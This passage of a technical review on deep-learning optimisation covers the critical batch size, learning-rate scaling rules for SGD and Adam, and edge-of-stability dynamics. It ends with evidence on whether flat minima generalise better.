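McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, tried to predict the critical batch size from the gradients. Let G be the full gradient, H the Hessian and S the covariance of single-example gradients. After one SGD step, the expected loss is approximately

L − η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HS)/B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with η is the gain from moving downhill. The terms with η² are the cost of curvature, both along the gradient and along the noise. The learning rate that minimises this expression is

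η_opt = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HS)/(GᵀHG)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. When B is far below B_noise, η_opt is roughly proportional to B. This is the linear scaling rule again, derived here by making the fastest progress per step. When B is far above B_noise, η_opt levels off at η_max, the best learning rate without noise. The expected drop in loss follows the same formula, so a step at B = B_noise makes half as much progress as a noiseless step.

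Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between updates and data:

(updates/minimum updates − 1) × (examples/minimum examples − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of updates.

Most of their measurements use a simpler noise scale, tr(S)/|G|², which equals B_noise only if the curvature is the same in every direction. This simpler scale usually gives the right order of magnitude for the critical batch size. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 2,000, and the measured critical batch size was 900. On ImageNet the figures were 30,000 and 15,000. But for a network that learned to reproduce images of house numbers, the noise scale was 2 and the critical batch size was 40.

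The noise scale also depends on the temperature. In the one-weight valley of the previous section, the weight's variance is ησ²/(2Bh), so its average squared gradient is ηhσ²/(2B). Dividing σ² by this gives a noise scale of 2B/(ηh). Lowering η/B by a factor of 16 should raise the noise scale 16-fold, because the weight settles closer to the bottom, where the slope is gentler. McCandlish and colleagues tested this on an image classifier and a language model by lowering η/B by that factor for a short stretch of training, changing η, B or both. Each time, the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then fell back when they restored the settings.

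We therefore can't use the noise scale to choose a temperature. It gives an efficient batch size for the temperature we have already chosen, and that batch size is larger for colder runs. The calculation includes only how much one step lowers the training loss, so it doesn't show which temperature leads to a better solution. McCandlish and colleagues note that if noise is useful over longer periods, the critical batch size will be smaller than their estimate.

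### Three regimes

In its other sense, the critical batch size is the batch size beyond which η/B no longer determines how training goes. In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) calculate it for a perceptron, a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each example has d coordinates, and its label is the sign of the first, x₁. The loss for an example is zero once the output has the correct sign and its magnitude exceeds a margin κ. Training starts from zero weights and stops when the loss is zero on all P examples.

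Examples near the boundary x₁ = 0 are hard to classify. Their density is proportional to |x₁|^χ, so a higher χ means fewer hard examples.

With small batches and a large learning rate, noise dominates. It pushes up the weights on the irrelevant coordinates until their overall size is proportional to η/B. To classify an example correctly despite them, the weight w₁ on the relevant coordinate must be larger than they are by a factor of roughly 1/|x₁|. The probability that an example lies within a distance s of the boundary is proportional to s^(1+χ), so the closest of P examples lies at a distance of about P^(−1/(1+χ)). Training therefore continues until

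w₁ ~ (η/B) P^γ, where γ = 1/(1+χ)

The first step alone raises w₁ to about η, whatever the batch size. If this is already more than (η/B)P^γ, the first step dominates and the final w₁ depends on η but not on B. The boundary between the two regimes lies where the two values are equal:

B* ~ P^γ

The learning rate cancels, so B* depends only on the data. For χ = 1, γ is ½ and B* grows as the square root of P, so four times as much data doubles B*. For χ = 0, the case of ordinary Gaussian data, B* would grow in proportion to P.

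The third regime is GD. When η/B falls below a value proportional to κ, the noise is too weak to matter and the margin determines how large the weights must grow. The final weights then depend on neither η nor B.

So η/B affects which zero-loss solution training reaches in this model, but within the noise-dominated regime it hardly changes the predicted labels. This is because all the weights grow in proportion to η/B, and multiplying all of a perceptron's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions. Moving to another regime can raise or lower the test error. For χ = 1, full-batch training with a large learning rate gave the lowest error.

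Sclocchi and Wyart also tested how well a stochastic differential equation describes these runs. Proofs that the equation approximates SGD generally require a vanishingly small learning rate, but Sclocchi and Wyart cite experiments where it also works at finite rates. At a fixed η/B, their small-batch runs all converged to the path the equation predicts, while large-batch runs left it. Their version of the equation treats every batch as fresh data, so it also fails late in training, once the number of unfitted examples falls to about d.

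Similar regimes appeared in two deep networks, one trained to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and the other to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. On MNIST, B* grew as P^0.2, so quadrupling the data raised it by only about a third. With a larger margin, the networks no longer settled in the first few steps, so the explanation based on the first step didn't apply. In the CIFAR-10 network with a large margin, stopping training early removed most of the effect of η and B on test performance.

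A dependence this weak may explain why Goyal and colleagues saw no change in their batch size limit when they used five times as much data. With an exponent of 0.2, B* would rise by only 38 per cent, which they could have missed because they doubled the batch size from one run to the next.

### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam and its variant AdamW divide each weight's step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients, which changes the scaling rule. Malladi and colleagues (2022) derived a square-root rule from a stochastic differential equation for Adam, according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A simpler argument leads to the same rule.

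Consider one weight with full gradient G and single-example noise of variance σ². The batch gradient is G + ξ, where ξ has standard deviation σ/√B. If the noise is much larger than G, the square root of the average squared gradient is also about σ/√B. Ignoring momentum, the step is then

−η (G + ξ)/(σ/√B) = −η√B G/σ − η√B ξ/σ

The first term moves the weight downhill and the second is noise with variance η². Over k steps, the weight moves downhill by kη√B G/σ and accumulates noise with variance kη². One step on a batch of kB with learning rate η′ moves it by η′√(kB) G/σ and adds noise with variance η′². Both match if

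η′ = √k η

For Adam, then, we should hold η/√B constant instead of η/B, and quadrupling the batch size calls for doubling the learning rate.

This argument fails when the noise no longer dominates the gradient. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam and a related optimiser grew as B raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, and then levelled off. Zhou and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the best learning rate peaks when the batch size reaches the noise scale and then declines. In one experiment by Smith and colleagues, dividing Adam's learning rate by five had nearly the same effect on test accuracy as multiplying the batch size by five, although the square-root rule would require multiplying it by 25. Test accuracy may be too coarse a measure to distinguish the linear rule from the square-root rule.

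### Language models

How much data Adam's running average covers also depends on the batch size. The coefficient β₂ sets how slowly the influence of old gradients decays. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves in about 14 updates, which is roughly 7,000 text sequences with a batch size of 512 but only 14 with a batch size of one.

*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping this half-life constant in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Multiplying the batch size by k then changes β₂ to β₂ᵏ, so reducing the batch size from 512 to one raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. With this change, training was stable even at a batch size of one, and small batches no longer had the disadvantage that an earlier study had found with β₂ fixed.

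They then tuned a model with 30 million weights at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. Between 1 and 1,024, the best learning rate rose only about threefold, whereas the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise. The threefold figure is not very precise, because at a batch size of 1 almost every learning rate they tried gave nearly the best loss. Still, it conflicts with McCandlish and colleagues' expectation that well-tuned runs have the same temperature. If η/√B measures the temperature for Adam, the best run at 1,024 had about a tenth of the temperature of the best run at 1.

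In a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD with a batch size of one matched AdamW with a batch size of 512. But the AdamW run used standard settings from earlier work. When Marek and colleagues tuned both learning rates in a smaller model, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied the upper limit on batch size. They took checkpoints of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, and continued training each one at several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes after two billion tokens. In both models, it was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale underestimated it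 by several orders of magnitude, so the noise scale's success on earlier tasks does not extend to these models.

This suggested starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training. OLMo 1B was trained on 608 billion tokens with a batch size that doubled twice, from 1,024 to 4,096, and a learning rate that was multiplied by √2 at each doubling. After a final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero, the loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for a constant batch of 1,024 and 2.551 for a constant batch of 4,096. The growing batch needed 43 per cent fewer updates than the constant small one. The differences in loss are tiny and come from one run per schedule, so the reduction in updates is the firmer result.

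Zhou and colleagues report that the trade-off formula of McCandlish and colleagues fails under a now common schedule, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of training and decays only at the end. The formula implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. This held in their runs when the target loss was high, but when it was low, larger batches needed less data. They replace the single critical batch size with two batch sizes, the smallest that can reach a given loss and the one that reaches it with the least data. Both grow as the target loss falls.

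The one-valley calculation for SGD suggests why there is a minimum batch size. In that calculation, noise keeps the average loss ησ²/(4B) above the bottom of the valley, so training with a small batch at a constant learning rate can't bring the average loss below that level. Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size in these runs, so increasing the batch size also lowered the temperature. McCandlish and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size, so the two studies measured different trade-offs.

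Zhou and colleagues also found that raising the batch size in stages from two to six million tokens gave a lower training loss than keeping it at four million. According to Smith and colleagues' argument, raising the batch size is partly equivalent to lowering the learning rate early, so the advantage might shrink once both runs reach their final learning rate decay.

Gradient noise may also grow during training. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, measured gradient variance at increasing distances from a model's random starting weights. The part of the variance that depended on distance grew roughly in proportion to distance in a model with 100 million weights, and as distance to the power 1.5 in a model with a billion. They measured along random directions, so the growth along an actual training path may differ. But a batch-size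 schedule based on this growth reached a lower validation loss than constant small or large batches did on the same number of tokens, and it used less than a tenth as many updates as the small-batch run. If the gradient variance σ² does grow this way during training, the Boltzmann temperature ησ²/(2B) of an SGD run rises even when η/B stays constant.

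## What does a large learning rate do when there is no noise?

When every batch contains the whole training set, there is no gradient noise. The learning rate η still affects which minima GD can settle in, because steps that are too large for a valley's curvature carry the weights out of it. This effect is missing from the thermodynamic account, in which zero noise means zero temperature and η should affect only how coarsely training follows the smooth downhill path.

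### The stability limit

Each step of GD in a valley of curvature h multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so GD can settle only if h < 2/η. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps from side to side but still gets closer to the bottom.

With many weights, the distance along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately in this way, so one steep direction is enough to make GD diverge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and GD converges. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, and GD diverges along the steep direction. Since sharpness is the largest curvature, GD can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/η.

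We can apply this to the earlier two-weight network, whose weights we now call u and v. Its loss is L = ½(uv − 1)², and every minimum has uv = 1 and sharpness u² + v².

| Minimum (u, v) | Sharpness | η = 0.2 (limit 10) | η = 0.5 (limit 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | stable | stable |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.1 | stable | unstable |
| (4, 1/4) | 16.1 | unstable | unstable |

Raising η from 0.2 to 0.5 rules out the minimum (3, 1/3) even without noise. But all the minima in this example give the same function, so the learning rate affects which weights training reaches but not the function the network learns.

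### Catapults

We can't tell from the stability limit where GD goes when it can't settle. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (4, 0.26), close to the minimum at (4, 1/4), with η = 0.2. The loss starts at 0.0008 and grows to about 17 by the seventh step. On the eighth step it drops to 0.01, and GD then settles near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is only 2.4.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this the catapult effect. They derive it for a network with n hidden units, no non-linearities, and one training example with input 1 and target 0. Let f be the network's output and λ the sum of its squared weights divided by n, which is close to the sharpness in wide networks. One step of GD changes them exactly as follows:

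fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + ηfₜ²·η/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

At first f²/n is tiny, so λ hardly changes. But if ηλ exceeds 2, f grows at every step until f²/n is no longer negligible. If ηλ − 4 is negative, λ then falls below 2/η and the loss shrinks to zero. If it is positive, λ rises and training diverges. Catapults therefore occur for learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of λ. For the run that started at (4, 0.26), this range is roughly 0.12 to 0.25, which includes 0.2.

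In experiments with ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs, the catapult range extended to learning rates of about 12/λ₀. The catapult takes about log n steps and usually happens within the first hundred. Learning rates in this range often gave the best test performance, though this doesn't establish that low sharpness is the reason.

GD sometimes ends closer to the limit. In *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026), the loss ℓ(z) depends on two weights only through their product z. If 3(ℓ‴)² − ℓ″ℓ⁗ is positive at the minimum, the learning rate η is small, and the sharpness starts slightly above 2/η, then the sharpness drifts down and ends just below 2/η. The expression is zero for squared error, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-weight example.

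### The edge of stability

Catapults happen when the sharpness starts above the limit. In many networks it starts far below the limit and then rises during training, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to follow the smooth downhill path, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

With ordinary learning rates, the sharpness stops rising at about 2/η. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which gives a limit of 200. When the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked, about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered around 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer spans. This regime is called the edge of stability.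 Wu and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that GD solutions had a sharpness near 2/η.

In another run, Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. This is good evidence that the step size, not just the shape of the loss, had been holding the sharpness down. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds a compatible pattern in five language models. It uses a substitute for sharpness, how much a model's predictions change when its weights are randomly disturbed, and this measure rose during pretraining as the models' schedules lowered the learning rate.

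Sharpening has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training. Networks also sharpen less when they are wide or shallow, or when the task is easy. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that when networks train on inputs altered to mislead them, sharpness rises at first and then oscillates with a downward trend.

### How oscillations reduce sharpness

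On a quadratic loss, exceeding the limit would end in divergence. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why networks behave differently by including the cubic term of the loss. Let λ be the sharpness at a reference point w, e the direction of greatest curvature, and x the distance of the weights from w along e. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w + xe) ≈ ∇L(w) + xλe + ½x²∇λ

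The first term is the ordinary slope. The second pulls the weights back along e, and overshoots if λ exceeds 2/η. The third comes from the cubic part of the loss and points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. It keeps this direction as the weights jump back and forth across the valley, because x² is positive on both sides. GD steps against the gradient, so this term always moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

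Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Also let α = −∇L·∇λ, which measures how fast ordinary downhill motion raises the sharpness, and β = |∇λ|². Under some simplifying assumptions,

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

These equations produce a cycle. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα at each step, and once it passes 2/η, the oscillations grow. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 205, each jump is 5 per cent longer than the last, so the oscillation grows a hundredfold in about 95 steps. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and once it drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again. The equations have the same form as a standard model of predator and prey populations.

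Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate the feedback with the loss e^(−p)q², where p and q are two weights. The valley floor lies at q = 0, and the curvature across it is 2e^(−p). Suppose η = 1, so the limit is 2. If the weights start at p = −0.5 and q = 0.1, this curvature is 3.3. After three steps, the size of q has grown to about 1. The fourth step then moves p to about 1.04, where the curvature is 0.7, and q shrinks from then on.

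The cycle has a lasting effect on the path of training. Damian and colleagues show that, over longer spans, GD approximately minimises the loss subject to the constraint that sharpness is at most 2/η. GD still moves downhill in directions that do not raise the sharpness. Their proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the limit. It also assumes that progressive sharpening occurs, so it does not explain why sharpness rises.

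Tarmoun and colleagues find that large steps can also change the function a linear classifier has learned when training stops. Training eventually approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, but with large steps, the weights can still have components in other directions after any finite number of steps. These components change the direction of the weight vector and therefore the classifier's predictions.

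### Averaging out the oscillations

Often several eigenvalues reach the limit together, and the resulting oscillations can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the average path. If q is now the average of x² over the oscillations, then x averages to zero and the smoothed weights follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½q∇λ)

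The oscillations thus act like a penalty on sharpness with strength q. The value of q follows from requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. Ordinary downhill motion raises the sharpness at a rate ηα and the penalty lowers it at a rate ½ηqβ, so q must equal 2α/β. With this value, the penalty removes exactly the part of the downhill motion that would raise the sharpness. The resulting path is called the central flow. When there are several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces q.

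Below the limit, the central flow is the same as gradient flow, the smooth path that GD approaches as its steps become very small. At the edge of stability, the two paths differ. In an experiment with a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, GD stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even when the measured loss goes up and down, because the oscillations temporarily raise the measured loss.

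The original derivation of the central flow is informal, but the flow predicts the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network well. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow by separating fast oscillations from slow changes in the weights, and its derivation covers cases with several unstable directions. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes a finer description that tracks the current oscillation. Averaging that oscillation over time gives the covariance matrix of the central flow, according to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026).

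### What batches add

Training on batches can make a minimum unstable even if the network fits every example perfectly there, so the gradient noise there is zero. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on Fashion-MNIST with GD almost to completion and then switched to SGD. The weights left the minimum that GD had been approaching and settled at another with slightly lower test error.

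Wu and colleagues explained such escapes in 2018 by analysing dynamical stability, that is, whether small displacements from a minimum grow or shrink. Suppose that, along one direction, the curvature of a single example's loss has mean h and variance s² across examples. A batch of B examples multiplies the displacement by 1 − η times that batch's average curvature. If the examples are drawn independently, the mean of the squared factor is (1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B. This is below 1 if

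ηh + (η/B)(s²/h) < 2

For example, if half the examples have a curvature of 0 and the other half 30, then h = 15 and s²/h = 15. With η = 0.1, the left side is 1.5 for GD, 1.65 for a batch size of 10 and 3 for a batch size of 1. SGD with a batch size of 1 leaves this minimum, while the other two can settle there. If every example had a curvature of 15, all three could settle there, so small batches favour minima where the examples have similar curvature.

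*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves more generally that reducing the batch size can lower the stability limit but never raise it. It also finds that the limit is already very close to GD's at moderate batch sizes. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) instead defines stability using random starting points. A minimum is stable if, for every neighbourhood of it, however small, SGD has a positive chance of ending in that neighbourhood from a set of starting points that isn't vanishingly small.

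These results concern minima, but the edge of stability appears during training, long before the network reaches one. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η in SGD, as sharpness does in GD. They found it in batch sharpness, the expected curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient:

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²]

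Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the batch's loss. In the example with curvatures of 0 and 30, the batch sharpness for single examples is 30, because examples with zero curvature also have zero gradient. The sharpness of the full loss is only 15.

When networks were trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with various learning rates and batch sizes, batch sharpness rose each time to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. Full-batch sharpness settled below that level, and it settled lower with smaller batches.

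SGD wobbles even when the curvature is low, because its gradients are noisy. To distinguish this wobble from instability, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. The change only made the wobble larger if it came before batch sharpness reached 2/η, but set off a catapult if it came afterwards. This suggests that 2/η is a stability limit for batch sharpness.

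Why the full-batch sharpness settles below 2/η was still unexplained. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the gap by adding gradient noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. Let ζ be the noise along e and τ² its variance for a batch:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ − ηζₜ

For the average sharpness to stay constant, the average of x² must again be 2α/β. But noise now adds η²τ² to x² at every step, so the first term must shrink x² by the same amount. This requires a negative y. For small ηy, the balance is −2ηy·(2α/β) = η²τ², and the sharpness settles at

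λ ≈ 2/η − ηβτ²/(4α)

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full-batch gradient descent (GD), 207.4 with a batch size of 1,000 and 190.8 with a batch size of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with GD and 131 with a batch size of 50.

Since τ² is proportional to 1/B, doubling the batch size should halve the gap between SGD and GD. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank as B to the power −1.27, somewhat faster than predicted. Drawing batches without replacement explains a small part of the difference. The predicted size of the gap depends heavily on the method used to measure α, so the tests support the formula's dependence on batch size better than its exact values. The derivation also treats noise as added to the gradient, whereas Andreyev and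 Beneventano argue that differences in curvature between batches make SGD behave differently from GD with added noise.

Momentum can raise or lower the limit, depending on batch size. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and 2(1 + m)/η for large ones, where m is the momentum factor. With m = 0.9 and η = 0.005, these values are 40 and 760. For small batches, SGD without momentum reached about the same sharpness with a learning rate of η/(1 − m). Its weights followed a different path, though, so runs with equal sharpness can end at different solutions.

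### Why does sharpness rise at all?

Cohen and colleagues could not explain progressive sharpening in 2021. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), Litman approaches it through the total change in the loss. If dₖ is the change in the weights at step k and rₖ an average curvature along that step, then after K steps of GD

Σ |dₖ|² (2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

The right side is bounded because the loss can't fall below its minimum. If the weights keep moving, so that the sum of |dₖ|² grows without limit, the weighted average of rₖ can't stay far below 2/η. Suppose η = 0.01, so 2/η = 200, and the loss falls by 1 in total. If the squared steps add up to 1, the weighted average curvature along them must be 198.

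This explains why a long run that keeps moving approaches the level 2/η from any starting point. But the equation also holds in a valley of constant curvature, where GD settles after a finite amount of movement and sharpness doesn't increase. The equation therefore doesn't explain why networks keep moving into sharper regions.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested whether the optimiser causes the rise in sharpness. They trained the same network from the same starting weights with ten optimisers, including several forms of momentum, and many learning rates. After they adjusted the learning rates for momentum, the curves of loss and sharpness almost coincided until the runs approached the edge of stability. The optimiser mainly affected where the sharpness stopped rising. Similar experiments on two other architectures gave curves of different shapes. These results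 suggest that the rise comes from the network, the data and the loss. At high enough learning rates, the sharpness ended below its initial value and no progressive sharpening occurred.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) shows one way training can increase sharpness, and proves it for a small classifier. The logistic loss curves most when an example's margin, its score in favour of the correct label, is near zero. The loss's second derivative is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. In this classifier, training moves some margins towards zero, so the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. The proof requires particular starting weights and data, and larger networks may sharpen for other reasons.

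Contrary to the simplest version of the temperature account, SGD noise can also increase sharpness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks with noisy labels in the limit of small learning rates. In these networks, SGD selects the minima where gradients vary least between batches. These are the flattest minima, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. For a two-layer network that copies two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the paper's formula gives a trace of 8, the lowest possible, if the noise is equal, and about 19 if one output has 100 times the noise variance of the other. Switching from SGD to GD stopped the drift towards sharper solutions.

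### Why one temperature is not enough

The formula of Liao and colleagues separates the effects of learning rate and batch size. If σ² is the variance of single-example gradients along e, then τ² is about σ²/B, and the sharpness settles at

λ ≈ 2/η − (η/B)·βσ²/(4α)

The first term depends on η alone, while the second is proportional to the temperature. If we double both η and B, starting from η = 0.01 and B = 50, the temperature stays the same. The second term also stays the same if α, β and σ² do not change, but the first falls from 200 to 100. The stability condition for a perfect fit also has one term in η and another in η/B.

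The stochastic differential equation behind the temperature account omits the effect a large learning rate has without noise. Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on central flows that with full batches, this equation reduces to gradient flow, which does not describe gradient descent at the edge of stability.

The stability limit also complicates the earlier finding by Jastrzębski and colleagues that sharpness tended to be lower when η/B was higher. Raising the learning rate increases the noise but also lowers the stability limit, so when an experiment varies η, we cannot attribute the whole effect to noise. We need both η and η/B to predict how sharp a solution SGD will reach.

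## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

A network generalises well if its error on new examples is low. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better than sharp ones, which is the main reason they study how learning rate and batch size affect sharpness. Their reasoning rests on three claims: these settings change flatness, flatter solutions tend to have lower test error, and flatness causes the lower error. The previous section supports the first claim, but the other two could still be false. For example, a high learning rate might reduce sharpness and also reduce test error for an unrelated reason.

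The usual argument for flatness is that the test loss forms a slightly different surface from the training loss, because it comes from different examples. If the bottom of a valley is in a slightly different place in the test loss, the trained weights miss it, which raises the test loss much more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. A second argument is that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because its weights can be rounded more coarsely, and solutions with short descriptions tend to generalise. Neither argument is a proof; the first, for example, depends on the assumption that new examples shift the valley without changing its shape.

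### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained each of six networks with two batch sizes, 256 examples and 10 per cent of the training set. They used Adam, started each network from five random points, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case.

Sharpness here is the largest rise in loss when each weight w moves by at most 0.001(|w| + 1) from the solution, expressed as a percentage of 1 + L, where L is the loss at the solution.

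| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
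| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch solutions were sharper and did worse on test data in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp valleys, and that large batches have too little noise to do this.

The experiment is good evidence that batch size affected both sharpness and test accuracy. However, the large-batch runs also made fewer updates per epoch (ten instead of 196 on CIFAR-10).

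### Too few steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large-batch runs did worse because they had made too few updates. They compared a batch size of 4,096 with one of 128 (256 for one network) and made three changes to the large-batch runs. First they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes. Then they computed the averages for batch normalisation over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch. Finally they trained for up to 32 times as many epochs, so that the large-batch run made as many updates as the small-batch run.

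A 44-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92.8 per cent accuracy with the small batch and 86.1 per cent with the unmodified large batch. Adding the three changes one after another raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.3, 90.5 and then 93.1 per cent. With all three changes, large-batch training was more accurate than small-batch training on five of six networks and 0.13 percentage points less accurate on the other.

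So large batches don't necessarily harm generalisation, and the later survey by Shallue and colleagues agrees. (A later section discusses full-batch training that matches SGD.) The result also counts against a simple temperature account. Under the square-root rule, making the batch 32 times larger cuts η/B to about a sixth, yet these runs tested equally well once they had taken enough steps.

This explanation may still hold even though Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, because Hoffer and colleagues found that staying at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the validation error had levelled off. While the learning rate was high, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew as the logarithm of the number of updates, so doubling the distance requires squaring the number of updates. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that the weights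 must cross higher barriers to travel farther, which takes exponentially longer.

The explanation assumes that good minima are wide and far from the initial weights. The experiments compared accuracy, not sharpness, so they don't show whether the longer runs found flatter solutions.

### The same function at any sharpness

A more basic objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and output

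f(x) = θ₂ · ReLU(θ₁x)

For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying the first layer's weights θ₁ by α and dividing the second layer's weights θ₂ by α therefore leaves the function unchanged. But it divides the curvatures along θ₁ by α² and multiplies those along θ₂ by α².

Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the earlier two-weight network is a rescaling of this kind, with α = 10. With α = 1,000, the sharpness would be about a million. Rescaling doesn't change the test error, so high sharpness alone can't cause poor generalisation.

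Dinh and colleagues also show that we can't avoid the problem by measuring the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. In these networks that volume is infinite for every minimum, because the region includes an endless strip of rescaled copies.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, point out that SGD would probably never reach such rescaled networks. Sharpness might still predict test error among the networks that training does reach. Rescaling is also better at raising sharpness than lowering it. In the two-weight network, it can raise the sharpness without limit but can't lower it below 2, so a low value might still be informative.

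One remedy, called adaptive sharpness, is to measure how fast the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1 per cent changes their product from 1 to 1.0201, whether they start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so both networks have the same adaptive sharpness.

### Correlations that vanish or reverse

In an early survey from 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, and sharpness measures performed best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). But those tests used small convolutional networks and small images.

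Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. The correlation was close to zero or negative.
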